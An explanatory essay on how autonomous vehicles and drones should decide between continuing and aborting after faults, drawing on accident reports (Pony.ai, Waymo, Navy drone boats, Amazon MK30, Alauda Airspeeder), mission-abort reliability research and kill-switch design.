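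A drone that leaves its motors running on the pad wastes some battery and endangers anyone near the blades, but one that cuts them too early falls. This is a reason to demand more evidence for "landed" than for "still flying". Requiring all three sensors to agree would reduce the chance of falsely detecting a landing from three in a million to one in a billion. But it would also leave the motors running after about three in every thousand landings, if each sensor misses a real landing as often as it registers a false one.

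### A shutdown is not a stop

A machine may not reach safety even when people have good reason to end its task. In another flight test, which the NTSB investigated, engineers noticed data dropouts and abnormal motor speeds in a remotely controlled aircraft and decided to end the flight. The pilot commanded an automatic landing. The aircraft descended a little, then its motors went to idle in the air and it came down vertically.

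Something similar happened in Fremont, California, on October 28, 2021, to a test car operating in driverless mode (NHTSA, 2022). The car belonged to Pony.ai, a developer of self-driving vehicles. According to the company's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-016* (2022), a diagnostic check wrongly flagged a tiny rounding error as a mismatch in the car's location and shut down the driving system while the car was moving. Less than two and a half seconds later, the car's momentum carried it into a street sign on the median. Nobody was hurt.

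Computers store most decimal fractions only approximately. In standard computer arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 comes to 0.30000000000000004, so a test for whether the sum equals exactly 0.3 fails. Programmers usually avoid this by ignoring differences below a small tolerance. The recall report does not include the faulty code, but this kind of error can make one position on a map look like two.

Nothing was wrong with the car's location, but the shutdown would have been dangerous even if something had been, because switching off the driving system leaves a moving car without a driver. At 25 mph, a car covers about 90 feet in two and a half seconds, and this one had just turned right, according to Insurance Journal (2022).

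Pony.ai corrected the code that evening and updated all three affected systems the next day. California suspended the company's driverless testing permit in December, and Pony.ai filed the recall the following March, after NHTSA requested it. The fix makes the check handle rounding errors correctly. The report describes no change to the shutdown, so a real mismatch might still have left a moving car without control. A safer response would keep a simple program running to steer and brake until the car stops.

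Cars that stop can still cause harm, especially if many stop at once. On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights. Some Waymo robotaxis stopped before the dark intersections with their hazard lights blinking. Fortune (2025) reports that others stopped in the middle, and drivers had to swerve around them. Waymo temporarily suspended its service.

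Drivers can usually get around one stopped car, but they may have no way through if cars stop at one intersection after another. Cars running the same software tend to stop for the same reason at the same time, so the harm can grow much faster than the number of cars. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) warns of hundreds of frozen robotaxis during an earthquake, flood or fire.

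The law professor Bryant Walker Smith argues in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* that the blackout shows the need for a minimum standard that a stop must meet to count as a minimal risk condition. He has pressed for one in SAE J3016 for four years. The standard would have to depend on the place, since the same stop can be harmless on a side street and dangerous in an intersection. It would also be hard to make the standard cover a whole fleet, because each car might meet it while the cars together blocked the city.

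### Struck while standing still

In July 2025, the US Navy held a test off California to showcase its leading drone boats. One boat stalled. While officials tried to fix a software problem, another drone boat struck its starboard side, vaulted over its deck and crashed back into the water, according to Reuters, which obtained videos. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) adds that the moving boat hit a wave just before the impact and afterward "appeared to continue on its course".

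This looks like a mission-persistence failure, but the public evidence is limited. The clip is brief and does not show whether the second boat had a fault before the collision. The Navy and both builders declined to comment. Reuters' only source on the cause, an anonymous one, blamed software failures and human error, including poor communication between the boats' onboard systems and separate autonomy software. If the poor communication kept a stop command or the stalled boat's position from reaching the second boat, the case would meet all three conditions.

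At sea, a vessel that cannot maneuver shows two red lights by night or two black balls by day, and most other vessels must keep out of its way. These signals protect a stalled boat only if a person or a working sensor on the other vessel detects them.

A boat with its engine off may also start again. In June 2025, during a separate Navy test, a drone boat under tow suddenly accelerated and capsized the support boat towing it, throwing the captain into the water. The Maritime Executive reports that someone had accidentally sent a command that started the drone boat's engine. A boat under tow should be considered stopped only if no remote command can start its engine.

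A human driver can also hit a stationary machine that is in plain view. On November 8, 2017, a small automated shuttle in Las Vegas was on its first day of carrying the public when a delivery truck ahead of it began backing into an alley. According to the NTSB's *Low-Speed Collision Between Truck-Tractor and Autonomous Shuttle, Las Vegas, Nevada* (2019), the shuttle detected the truck 45 meters away and began to slow at 30 meters. It was programmed to stop three meters from any obstacle. At 3.1 meters, with the shuttle moving at barely half a mile per hour, the attendant pressed an emergency stop button as a precaution, and the shuttle stopped. Eleven seconds later, the truck's right front tire hit it, causing minor damage and no injuries.

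The truck driver had seen the shuttle coming and assumed it would stop a "reasonable" distance away. Then he looked to the other side, where a pedestrian was crossing the alley. Investigators confirmed that the shuttle was visible from his seat. The NTSB named his backing up and his expectation that the shuttle would stop far enough away as the probable cause, and police cited him for backing into an exit-only alley.

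The three-meter gap would have been enough if the truck had been parked, but it was still moving toward the shuttle. The truck took 11 seconds to close the gap, an average of about 0.6 mph, so the shuttle could have kept clear by backing up at less than walking pace, provided that the road behind it was empty. But it could not leave its programmed path by itself, and the emergency button had turned off its motor. The attendant could drive it only with a hand-held controller, which was in a closed compartment. The horn was on the same controller, so he and the passengers waved, and he hit the window with his palm.

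The NTSB listed the attendant's inability to take manual control as a contributing cause. The operator, Keolis, then required attendants to keep the controller within reach throughout each trip. This was a good fix, although the attendant had said that manual mode was not meant for emergencies, which was consistent with company policy at the time. The fix also depends on having an attendant. A shuttle without one would have to sound its own horn, and perhaps back up by itself, which would require it to detect anyone behind it.

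### Safe states

Nevada law, which the NTSB quotes in its report on the shuttle, defines a minimal risk condition as "a reasonable safe state" that may include a complete stop. The word "may" is important because stopping is only one way to reach safety. A **safe state** is a condition that a machine can reach with the equipment that still works and can hold until help arrives, without putting anyone in unreasonable danger. The usual safe state differs from one type of machine to another:

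| Machine | Usual safe state | What it needs to get there | When that state is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | Stopped out of traffic, with the parking brake and hazard lights on | Steering, brakes and a view of the road for several seconds | A person is under the car, or it is standing on a rail crossing |
| Train | Stopped, with signals holding other trains back | Brakes that engage when power is lost | The signals do not detect the train, or it is on fire in a tunnel |
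| Aircraft | On the ground with its motors off | Lift and control all the way down | People or obstacles occupy the landing spot |
| Boat | Afloat, clear of traffic, and anchored or holding its position | Enough propulsion and steering to leave the channel | Wind or current carries it toward rocks or other vessels |
| Spacecraft | Coasting on an orbit that meets nothing, with power and radio contact | Control of its orientation, and enough propellant to move away | It is already on a collision course |

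A train is the easiest of these machines to make fail-safe, because friction can stop it without its motors. But a stopped train still depends on the signals behind it to keep the next train from hitting it, as Fort Totten showed. If a train catches fire in a tunnel, it is usually safer to continue to the next station or the open air, so an automatic rule that stops it at once could trap passengers in the smoke.

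A spacecraft has no brakes, so in the last few seconds before the collision, DART would have coasted into MUBLCOM even with its thrusters off. Designers can choose an approach path that will miss the other spacecraft if the thrusters stop working. Coasting is then safe for most of the approach, although the final approach to a docking port has to aim at the target.

For aircraft, the safe state depends on what is below. When an MK30 has a serious problem, it can perform what Amazon calls a safe contingent landing, in which it switches from forward flight to hovering, scans its surroundings and lands on a clear spot. On February 21, 2025, Amazon deliberately made this difficult at Pendleton by putting a cart in the delivery area and having an employee fly another drone above the hovering MK30. The NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report* (2025) records that the MK30 hit the ground or an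 object and was substantially damaged. It is reasonable to risk a crash at a closed range to find such a weakness, because a drone over a crowded street may also find no clear spot.

### When a machine has to keep working

A fail-safe design is enough for a machine that reaches its safe state just by losing power. If the machine needs working equipment to get there, that equipment has to be fail-operational, meaning it must keep working after a fault until the machine reaches that state. A city car may need its steering and brakes for a few seconds, a drone needs lift for a minute or more, and an airliner over an ocean may need one good engine for three hours.

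The longer a backup has to run, the more reliable it must be. If a backup fails at random once in every 10,000 hours of use, its chance of failing is roughly one in 600,000 during a one-minute landing and one in 3,300 during three hours over the ocean. These odds apply only if whatever broke the main system leaves the backup unharmed, which was not true of the safeguard in Yokohama.

Fail-operational designs also need more parts. If two sensors disagree, the software can tell that one is wrong but not which one. That is enough for a train, which can brake whenever the sensors disagree, but a drone in the air still needs to know its altitude. With three sensors, the software can reject the one that disagrees with the other two and carry on, as the MK27's landing check did. Once one sensor has failed, the software can't tell which of the remaining two is right if they disagree. A sensible design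 therefore lands the drone while those two still agree, instead of finishing the delivery.

The same applies to computers and power supplies. Amazon says it designs out single points of failure, such as one power source feeding both a component and its backup. It also disables the MK30's primary flight computer in test flights to check that the backup can bring the drone home.

### A drone loses a motor

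A multirotor drone steers by changing the thrust of its propellers. Each propeller also twists the drone in the direction opposite to its spin, so half of them turn clockwise and half counterclockwise, which cancels the twists.

A drone with four motors cannot hover without spinning after losing one. It has to cut the motor opposite the dead one to avoid tipping over. The remaining two turn in the same direction, so nothing cancels their twisting force on the body. Each carries half the weight instead of a quarter, so it must be able to produce at least twice its normal hovering thrust. Experimental drones have landed while spinning this way, with software controlling their tilt.

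Six motors are better, but by less than one might expect. Number them 1 to 6 around a circle, with odd and even motors spinning in opposite directions, and let motor 1 fail. If f₂ to f₆ are the thrusts of the others, the drone stays level from front to back only if

f₂ + f₆ = f₃ + f₅ + 2f₄

and it keeps its heading only if

f₃ + f₅ = f₂ + f₄ + f₆

Substituting the second equation into the first gives 3f₄ = 0, so motor 4, opposite the dead one, must be off. The remaining four can then hold the drone level and steady in still air, each at one and a half times its normal thrust. But motor 4 can't push down, so if countering a gust would require it to, the drone must either tilt or let its heading drift, which is much safer. Other six-motor layouts keep full control after losing certain motors but not others.

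With eight evenly spaced motors spinning in alternating directions, the drone can keep its heading and have some thrust left at every working motor, so it can correct a gust in either direction:

| Motors | After losing one | Highest thrust needed from any motor, compared with normal hovering |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Can stay up only while spinning | 2 times |
| 6 | Can hover in still air but cannot always hold its heading | 1.5 times |
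| 8 | Keeps control of both tilt and heading | 1.4 times |

These are minimums for hovering, and the motors need more thrust to steer and handle wind. Extra motors add weight and cost, and they don't help if a drone's only battery fails.

The MK30 has six propellers, but it also has wings and flies like a plane between takeoff and landing, so these equations do not apply to it directly. Amazon tests the drone by using software to stop one motor in flight and checking that it can return to the launch site. But returning is not always the best choice. From its maximum range of 7.5 miles, at its usual 67 mph, the drone would take almost seven minutes to get back, perhaps longer on five motors, and another failure during that time could bring it down. Landing immediately reduces the time at risk but may put the drone in somebody's yard.

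Accidents can also go less smoothly than the test. In Waco, Texas, in November 2025, an MK30 clipped an internet cable after a delivery and damaged its propellers. It made a safe contingent landing, and FOX Business' *Amazon investigated by FAA after delivery drone strikes internet cable* (2025) describes a video that appears to show it descending slowly. The drone that lost a propeller in Huntington Woods a year later came down out of control. A witness quoted in WXYZ's *Amazon delivery drone crashes into Huntington Woods garage* said it ended up pinned between the garage roof and an electrical cable. According to the FAA's preliminary report, quoted in Mint's *FAA launches probe after Amazon delivery drone strikes Michigan home garage*, it became entangled in power lines.

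The motor test stops one motor cleanly, whereas a cable can tear off a propeller, jerk the drone sideways and damage other parts, all near the ground. The Michigan crash therefore does not show that the test was wrong. The FAA and the NTSB are investigating, according to Aviation Week's *Amazon Crash Focuses Attention On Drone Delivery Expansion Plans* (2026). Until they report, the two accidents suggest only that a drone able to fly without one motor may still be unable to recover from whatever disabled the motor.

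A parachute changes the answer because it lets a drone come down without any working motors. The speed of the descent is approximately

v = √(2mg / ρCA)

where m is the drone's mass, g is the acceleration due to gravity, ρ is the density of the air, C is the parachute's drag coefficient and A is its area. The MK30 weighs about 83 pounds. With a drag coefficient of 1, it would need a parachute some 18 feet across to come down at 11 mph. It would then hit the ground with about one-fiftieth of the energy of an unbraked fall from 217 feet.

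That is still a heavy object landing at the speed of a runner, and nobody can steer it. If it came down from 217 feet, a 10 mph wind would carry it roughly 190 feet sideways. The parachute also adds weight to a drone that can carry only five pounds. Parachutes need height to open, and a fall from the MK30's delivery height of 13 feet lasts less than a second. A parachute would probably have been useless in Huntington Woods, where the drone was just climbing out of the yard.

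A parachute might have softened the falls at Pendleton, but only with a suitable trigger. The software had registered that both drones were on the ground, so a release that relied on the same altitude reading would not have deployed the parachute. An accelerometer offers a separate trigger, because its reading drops toward zero as soon as the drone begins to fall freely, whatever the lidar shows.

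## How to decide between continuing and aborting

An accelerometer can trigger a parachute because free fall is hard to mistake for anything else. Most signs of trouble are more ambiguous. A wheel that turns slightly too fast, or two position readings that disagree, may or may not indicate a fault, so the machine needs a rule for when to abort its task.

### Giving up a goal

Artificial intelligence researchers have studied general rules for when a program can drop a goal. In *Intention is choice with commitment*, Cohen and Levesque (1990) set out such rules for agents, meaning people or programs that act on goals. Under one version, which they call fanatical commitment, an agent keeps a goal until it believes that it has achieved the goal or never can. A program's "beliefs" here are what its stored data imply.

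*Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) distinguishes three strategies. The right-hand column applies them to a cart delivering a meal.

| Commitment | The agent keeps its intention until | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | It believes it has succeeded | The cart keeps trying after builders have walled up the ward door |
| Single-minded | It believes it has succeeded or no longer can | The cart gives up at the wall |
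| Open-minded | It believes it has succeeded, or it no longer has the goal | The cart also gives up if the kitchen cancels the meal |

Rao and Georgeff proved that a blindly committed agent always ends up believing it has succeeded. Such an agent, by definition, keeps its intention until it has that belief, and another of their axioms rules out keeping an intention forever. The proof doesn't require the belief to be true, so to show that the agent really succeeds, they had to add an axiom that its beliefs are true. They concede that real agents often find this axiom hard to satisfy.

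A single-minded vehicle keeps going until its data indicate that it has reached its goal or no longer can. The hospital cart with the broken wheel sensor therefore drives on toward the stairs after passing the ward door, because its data still indicate that it has not arrived and can. The DART spacecraft was in much the same position when it hit its target. Amazon's MK30 drones at Pendleton had the opposite problem, because their software registered success too early.

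Under single-minded commitment, an agent drops a goal only when it believes the goal is achieved or impossible, and both beliefs depend on the same faulty data. Cohen and Levesque also describe a looser, "relativized" commitment, which lets the agent drop a goal when it believes some other specified condition holds. An abort rule such as "give up if a sensor is faulty" fits this form. It is an improvement because a fault rarely makes a task impossible. A drone with a cracked propeller, for example, may well complete its delivery. But the agent must still believe that the condition holds, which requires evidence from outside the faulty part. The rule also treats belief as all or nothing, although a machine often has grounds only for suspicion.

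### How strong a suspicion?

Suppose that stopping costs S whether or not the fault is real. Continuing costs H if the fault is real and nothing if it is not. If p is the probability that the fault is real, continuing costs pH on average, so stopping is cheaper when

pH > S, or p > S/H

Stopping can be justified even when a fault is unlikely. If the harm from continuing with a fault would be 50 times as bad as a stop, stopping is justified when the probability of a fault is above 2 percent.

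To use the threshold, the machine needs a value for p. Take a fleet in which one trip in 1,000 has a serious fault. An alarm catches 95 percent of the faults and sounds falsely on 1 percent of the sound trips. In 100,000 trips, the average results are:

| | Alarm | No alarm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty trips | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Sound trips | 999 | 98,901 | 99,900 |

Only 95 of the 1,094 alarms, or about 8.7 percent, are real. The alarm catches nearly every fault, but trips without a fault outnumber faulty ones by 999 to 1, so even a small false-alarm rate produces far more false alarms than real ones.

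If H is 50 and S is 1, as it might be for a car that can stop safely on a quiet street, the threshold is 2 percent. The car should stop at every alarm, even though more than nine in ten of those stops will be unnecessary. Stopping for all 1,094 alarms gives a total loss of 1,094, while driving on gives 95 × 50 = 4,750.

Cutting a drone's motors in flight might do 30 units of harm, because the drone then falls. The threshold for cutting them is 60 percent, and an 8.7 percent suspicion is far below that. If a controlled landing on the nearest clear spot does 3 units of harm, its threshold is 6 percent, and the same alarm is a good reason to land. Designers can therefore give each response its own threshold, so that a weak suspicion triggers only a mild response.

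The formula assumes that stopping prevents all the harm. If a real fault still causes harm R after the machine stops, stopping prevents only H − R of the harm, and the threshold rises to S/(H − R). When R is nearly as large as H, stopping may not be worthwhile even if the fault is certain.

### Adding a second alarm

Suppose the fleet adds a second alarm that is as accurate as the first and independent of it. Both alarms go off on about 90 faulty trips and 10 fault-free ones, so a double alarm means a real fault about 90 percent of the time. But a rule requiring both alarms misses almost 10 percent of faults, compared with 5 percent for a single alarm.

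A lone alarm now means much less than before, because the other alarm's silence is evidence too. It signals a real fault only about 0.5 percent of the time, which is below the car's threshold of 2 percent. The best rule depends on how bad the harm is. With S = 1, the total costs over 100,000 trips are:

| Rule | Faults missed | Needless stops | Cost if H = 50 | Cost if H = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
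| Never stop | 100 | 0 | 5,000 | 100,000 |
| One alarm, stop when it sounds | 5 | 999 | 1,344 | 6,094 |
| Two alarms, stop if both sound | 9.75 | 10 | 588 | 9,850 |
| Two alarms, stop if either sounds | 0.25 | 1,988 | 2,100 | 2,338 |

A car with two alarms should stop only when both sound if the likely harm is a dented bumper, but when either sounds if somebody may die. Levitin and Xing (2026), in *Optimizing Mission Abort Policy with Threshold Voting of Imperfect Shock Detectors*, study a more general version of this problem, in which several unreliable detectors vote and the abort rule depends on how far the mission has progressed. They apply it to a surveillance drone.

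The second alarm helps this much only if it is independent of the first. If both alarms read the same sensor and always sound together, the second adds nothing and the chance of a real fault stays at 8.7 percent. Even if only one false alarm in ten has a cause that also sets off the other alarm, such as rain on both sensors, a double alarm means a real fault only about 45 percent of the time. That is below the 60 percent needed to cut a drone's motors, but a designer who assumed independence would have calculated 90 percent.

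### Turning back early, carrying on late

The threshold assumes the decision is made only once. On a real trip, the consequences of continuing or aborting change as the machine gets closer to its destination and farther from home. Reliability engineers study **mission abort policies**, which are rules for when to abandon a mission and try to save the machine.

Myers (2009), in *Probability of Loss Assessment of Critical k-Out-of-n:G Systems*, studied aircraft that abandon their mission after certain failures and enter a recovery phase. A k-out-of-n system works as long as at least k of its n parts do, like a plane that can fly on any two of its four engines. Karimi, Tavangar and Finkelstein (2025), in *New Optimal Mission Abort Policies for Coherent Systems Using Signature*, credit Myers with proving that an abort policy makes such systems less likely to fail. They extend the idea to more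 complicated systems, which abort after a set number of parts have failed. Raising that number makes the mission more likely to succeed but delays the rescue until more parts have failed.

*Optimal mission abort policy for partially repairable heterogeneous systems* (Cha, Finkelstein and Levitin, 2018) separates major failures, which end the mission, from minor ones, which the system can repair during the mission. Under its rule, the system aborts after too many minor failures, provided that enough of the mission remains.

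That last condition is common in this research, and a small example shows why. A drone is on a 20-minute one-way flight. It is damaged on the way and from then on has a 2 percent chance of crashing each minute. Flying back takes as long as it has already flown. Losing the drone costs 100, and failing to deliver costs another 10.

| Minute of damage | Crash risk if it turns back | Crash risk if it carries on | Average cost of turning back | Average cost of carrying on |
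|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4% | 30% | 14.0 | 33.5 |
| 5 | 10% | 26% | 19.6 | 28.8 |
| 8 | 15% | 22% | 24.9 | 23.7 |
| 10 | 18% | 18% | 28.3 | 20.1 |
| 15 | 26% | 10% | 36.1 | 10.6 |

Turning back is the better choice until about seven and a half minutes into the flight. From then until the halfway point, turning back is still safer for the drone, but not by enough to make up for the lost delivery. After halfway, continuing is both safer and more useful.

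If the drone also has to fly home after delivering, carrying on means at least 20 more minutes in the air, so the switch to carrying on comes much later. Turning back is the better choice until between the 16th and 17th minutes. A rule to "carry on late" therefore needs to specify how late, which depends heavily on what happens after the delivery.

In *Optimal mission abort policy for the heterogeneous two-component system*, Levitin and Finkelstein (2026) found the same pattern in a more complex case. Two servers run the same 100-hour computing task while hackers attack them. The first attack on a server has a 30 percent chance of corrupting its data, and each later attack is more dangerous. Either server can complete the task alone. A server that aborts has to move its data to safe storage. This takes longer the more data it has produced, and only one server can do it at a time.

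If the penalty for losing one server's data is 0.9 times the penalty for failing the whole task, a server should abort after its first attack, but only in the first 26 percent of the mission. If the ratio is 0.1 or less, it should never abort. Levitin and Finkelstein also recommend cancelling a mission before it starts if the expected losses, even under the best abort rule, are greater than the penalty for not attempting it.

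### When the warnings are unreliable

The server model assumes that every attack is detected and counted correctly. Luo, Xing and Levitin (2025), in *Optimal mission aborting under imperfect shock detection*, point out that real monitoring systems miss some shocks and report others that never happened.

*Optimal Abort Policy for Mission-Critical Systems under Imperfect Condition Monitoring* (Sun, Hu and Ye, 2025) deals with a similar problem in a simulated drone that inspects power lines. The drone flies 25 minutes to the site and works there for 135 minutes. Once a minute, a monitor compares its speeds and turning rates with what they should be and shows a red or green light. The light is red in 89.9 percent of checks on a defective drone and 26.3 percent on a healthy one.

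A single red light is weak evidence of a defect, because healthy drones produce one about every four minutes. The policy therefore updates the probability that the drone is defective after each light. Each red light multiplies the odds of a defect by 0.899/0.263, or about 3.4, and each green light divides them by about 7.3. If the probability starts at 1 percent, four red lights in a row raise it to 58 percent, and one green light then lowers it to 16 percent, ignoring any defects that develop in the meantime.

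This calculation treats each light as independent evidence about the drone's condition. If a steady crosswind caused all four red lights, they provide little more evidence than one light would, just as two alarms that rely on the same sensor provide little more than one.

Sun and colleagues proved that the best policy can have three stages:

1. Early in the mission, abort if a defect is likely enough.
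2. In the middle, abort only if the evidence of trouble falls between a lower and an upper limit.
3. Near the end, carry on regardless of the lights.

The upper limit in the middle stage means that a drone in very bad condition should continue. The flight home also takes time, and a drone close to failure will probably crash on the way, so aborting gives up the mission and saves little. This is the case where R is close to H in the earlier formula.

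They then simulated 10,000 flights, with failure rates set unrealistically high to produce enough failures to compare. They set the cost of a failed mission and the cost of a lost drone at 2,000 each. Their policy completed 68.1 percent of missions and lost 18.8 percent of drones. A much simpler rule, which aborts after a set number of red lights within a set period, completed 66.8 percent and lost 19.8 percent. Its average cost was about 5 percent higher.

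The elaborate policy's advantage grew to about 16 percent when some defects led to failure quickly and others slowly, because the simple rule could not account for the difference. But an operator who has to explain the rule to pilots and regulators could reasonably prefer the simpler counting rule, at least until there is good data on how defects develop.

### Where the sums can go wrong

Most of the evidence for these policies comes from proofs and simulations. *Mathematical modelling of mission-abort policies* (Rodrigues, Cavalcante and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 59 papers, nearly all published since 2018, and found no sign that anyone used the policies in practice. Drones were the most common subject.

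**Fault rates are hard to know.** The example fleet had a fault on one trip in 1,000. If the true rate is one in 10,000, only 0.9 percent of alarms are real. If it is one in 100, 49 percent are. The car should ignore an alarm if the rate is below about one fault in 4,700 trips. To be 95 percent confident that the rate is that low, the operator would need about 14,000 trips in a row without a fault, and might have to start again with a new software version.

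The drone's decision is less sensitive to the assumed fault rate. After a single alarm, cutting the motors would make sense only if more than about one flight in 64 had a serious fault. An operator with only a rough idea of the true rate can still rule out one that high.

The records may also be wrong. The track circuit near Rosslyn missed trains for years before anyone recorded a fault. If technicians fail to find an intermittent fault and log the alarm as false, the fault rate will look too low and the alarm less reliable than it is, which makes the next alarm easier to dismiss. *Adaptive Mission Abort Planning Integrating Bayesian Parameter Learning* is about learning unknown quantities as evidence comes in, but learning from mislabeled alarms would reinforce the error.

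Rodrigues and colleagues also found little work on common-cause failures, a gap researchers have begun to fill. For example, *Mission abort in asynchronous redundant systems under multi-type shocks* (Levitin and Xing, 2026) includes both shocks that hit one component and shocks that hit several at once.

**The end of a mission may be the most dangerous part.** "Carry on late" makes sense if the remaining risk shrinks with the remaining time. That is plausible for a damaged drone in level flight, but not for a landing or a docking, where most of the danger is in the last few moments. The airlines' abort rule for unstable approaches applies near the end of a flight because the landing is still ahead and another attempt usually takes only some extra time and fuel. DART had also nearly reached its target when the case for aborting was strongest. A crew or designer who learned "carry on late"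 as a general rule would have a mathematical justification for plan continuation bias.

**The decision model may leave out bystanders.** Rodrigues and colleagues describe two standard objectives: maximizing the chance of mission success while keeping the machine's chance of survival above a set level, and minimizing total cost. Neither has a separate term for harm to people on the ground. Sun and colleagues mention danger to human lives as part of the cost of a system failure, and a modeler can include it by raising that cost. But if every crash has the same cost, the model doesn't account for where the machine comes down.

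Suppose the last five minutes of the 20-minute, one-way flight are over a town, where a crash does an extra 1,000 in harm. If the damage happens at minute 10, the expected loss from carrying on rises from 20 to about 107, while the expected loss from turning back is still 28. The drone should turn back if the damage happens at any point until well into the 17th minute, when it is so far over the town that turning back is no better. Landing in a field before the town may be better than either.

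The upper limit in the middle stage of Sun and colleagues' policy looks much worse when the risk to people below the route is considered. If a drone will probably crash whatever it does, continuing adds little to its owner's expected costs. But for the people below, the likely crash is the best reason to bring the drone down somewhere empty while its landing place can still be chosen.

**An operator can set the cost of a failed mission too high.** In the one-way example without the town, a failed delivery cost a tenth as much as the drone. If the operator sets that cost at half the cost of the drone or more, the drone should never turn back, even if the damage happens at takeoff. The calculation is correct, but the operator's figure has determined the result before the flight begins.

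The same thing happens if the car's operator rates the harm of a stop at 5 instead of 1, perhaps because late arrivals make its quarterly report look bad. The threshold for stopping then rises from 2 to 10 percent. A single alarm is real 8.7 percent of the time, so the car now drives on after every one. Over 100,000 trips, it causes 5,000 units of harm, as much as it would with no alarm.

An operator can arrive at the same 10 percent threshold without exaggerating the loss from a stop. If it values that loss correctly at 1 but pays for only a fifth of the harm, it compares 1 with 10 instead of 50. Some recent work explicitly aims at the operator's profit. *Optimal inspection timing in missions with expected profit-based abort policy* (Levitin and Xing, 2026) argues for policies that balance profits and operating costs against penalties for aborts and failures. In such a calculation, an injured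 bystander counts only as much as the penalty the operator expects to pay. Making the operator liable for the full harm would bring the car's threshold back to 2 percent, and a regulator could also set it there directly.

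## Lost links and kill switches

The right stopping threshold from a regulator and the right decision from a pilot won't stop a machine if the order never reaches its motors. On July 4, 2019, at Goodwood Aerodrome in southern England, a pilot noticed almost at once that his 95-kilogram electric aircraft, the Airspeeder Mk II, had stopped responding. A colleague beside him tried to cut its power with a separate kill switch, which had worked in a test before takeoff but now had no effect. The aircraft climbed to about 8,000 feet, into airspace where airliners wait to land at Gatwick, and fell when its battery ran out.

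An operator on the ground normally ends a flight by radio. If the radio link fails, the craft must respond suitably on its own, or the operator needs a second way to reach it.

### Five responses to a lost link

Links to unmanned craft drop out routinely, so designers decide in advance what the craft will do without instructions.

| Response | What it depends on | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the last command | The link coming back soon | The craft flies on until its fuel or battery runs out |
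| Hover or circle | A position reading and power to spare | Wind carries the craft away if it has no position reading |
| Fly home | A position reading, a clear route and enough power | The craft heads the wrong way or hits something |
| Land where it is | A height reading and clear ground | It comes down on a road, on water or on people |
| Terminate the flight | A working trigger and empty ground below | It falls on somebody, or a false alarm destroys a sound aircraft |

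Holding the last command is reasonable for a fraction of a second but dangerous if it continues indefinitely, especially when the craft has a lot of fuel. The short hold is useful because many gaps in a radio signal are brief, and a craft that reacted to every one would be hard to fly. *Alauda Airspeeder Mk II* (2021), the report on the Goodwood accident by Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch (AAIB), also covers a 25-kilogram drone that flew away in Latvia in May 2020 with fuel for 90 hours, enough to travel 6,300 kilometers at 70 km/h. The authorities closed the airspace around Riga's airport, and the drone was found in a tree 13 days later.

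Hovering works only until the craft's power runs low, when it will need another response. Flying home is more useful, but it relies on navigation equipment that may also have failed. In another case from the AAIB's report, a drone with a compass error dropped into manual mode. By the time its pilot realized that it was not responding to the return-home command, the drone was out of sight, and it drifted on the wind until it hit the roof of a house.

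The RQ-7B Shadow, a US military reconnaissance drone, has a termination system designed to be gentler than a fall: it stops the engine and then opens a parachute. According to *RQ-7B Adverse Procedures*, the ground crew can trigger the system, and it can also trigger itself after a catastrophic failure or loss of the radio signal from the ground. The system won't operate below 500 feet or above 2,000 feet, presumably because the parachute needs height to open and drifts too far if it opens high up. A craft climbing as fast as the Airspeeder did would pass through that range in about 45 seconds.

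### Sixty-five seconds of control

Alauda, a small Australian company, had built the Airspeeder as a three-quarter-size version of a racing aircraft meant to carry a person. It was flying for about 200 guests on a roof terrace, while some 35,000 people attended a public event about a mile away. After 65 seconds, as the aircraft began a climbing turn, it leveled itself without a command from the pilot. It then rose at about 2,000 feet per minute, slowing as the battery weakened, and drifted with the wind for more than four minutes before it started to fall.

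This was the response that Alauda had designed. If the link failed, the flight controller froze the throttle and used its motion sensors to level the aircraft. Each step sounds cautious, but together they can produce a climb. A quadcopter flies forward by tilting, so only part of its thrust holds it up. To keep its height at a tilt of angle θ, it needs

thrust = weight / cos θ

A craft tilted at 30 degrees needs thrust of about 1.15 times its weight to hold its height. If it levels itself at the same throttle, all the thrust points upward, and the extra 15 percent makes it climb. The Airspeeder had already begun to climb, so its throttle was probably set even higher.

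An Alauda aircraft without input from its pilot would not come down until its battery was flat, which could take up to eight minutes, although according to the company's safety documents it would "lose altitude gradually and crash land". The Yokohama train's motor controllers also kept their last direction without any time limit.

The company preferred this to cutting the power at once because it gave the pilot a chance to regain the link and the crew time to move people away. That is a fair argument for a pause of a second or two. But the aircraft had no GPS and could not return by itself, so if the link stayed down, only the kill switch could end the flight before the battery ran out.

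The Airspeeder hit a wheat field at about 51 mph, 40 meters from occupied houses. The AAIB calculated an impact energy of 24,800 joules. European rules bar operators from intentionally flying smaller drones over uninvolved people if the drones could hit someone with more than 80 joules. The wind was light, but a steady 20-knot wind from the northeast could have carried the aircraft more than two miles in the roughly six minutes after control failed, far enough to reach Chichester, a city of about 27,000 people.

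This case meets all three conditions for a mission-persistence failure. The link or the equipment at one end of it had a fault, the aircraft kept carrying out its last command, and ending the flight within the first few seconds would probably have dropped it on the airfield. The AAIB could not establish why the link failed, but considered radio interference or a failure of the onboard controls the most likely causes.

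### The kill switch, part by part

The kill switch was independent in some respects, with its own battery, radio and frequency. To use it, a crew member typed a command on a laptop, and a transmitter dangling from the laptop's USB cable sent the command to the aircraft. The command was supposed to open a relay, an electrically operated switch, and cut power to the flight controller. The motors would then receive no commands and stop.

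Alauda had chosen a "normally closed" relay, which lets current through unless something opens it, so a dead kill switch left the flight controller running. The company wanted to keep a failed kill switch from bringing down a healthy aircraft, but this also meant the switch could fail unnoticed. The AAIB would have preferred a "normally open" relay, which needs power to stay closed, so that a dead switch would stop the motors.

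That change would have covered only some of the ways the switch could fail. If its battery works but its radio receives no signal, a normally open relay also stays closed, unless the circuit also requires a continuous signal from the ground.

| What goes wrong | Normally closed relay, as built | Normally open relay | Normally open relay that needs a continuous signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| The switch's battery dies | Motors run on | Motors stop | Motors stop |
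| The switch's radio loses its signal | Motors run on | Motors run on | Motors stop |
| The relay's contacts stick together | Motors run on | Motors run on | Motors run on |

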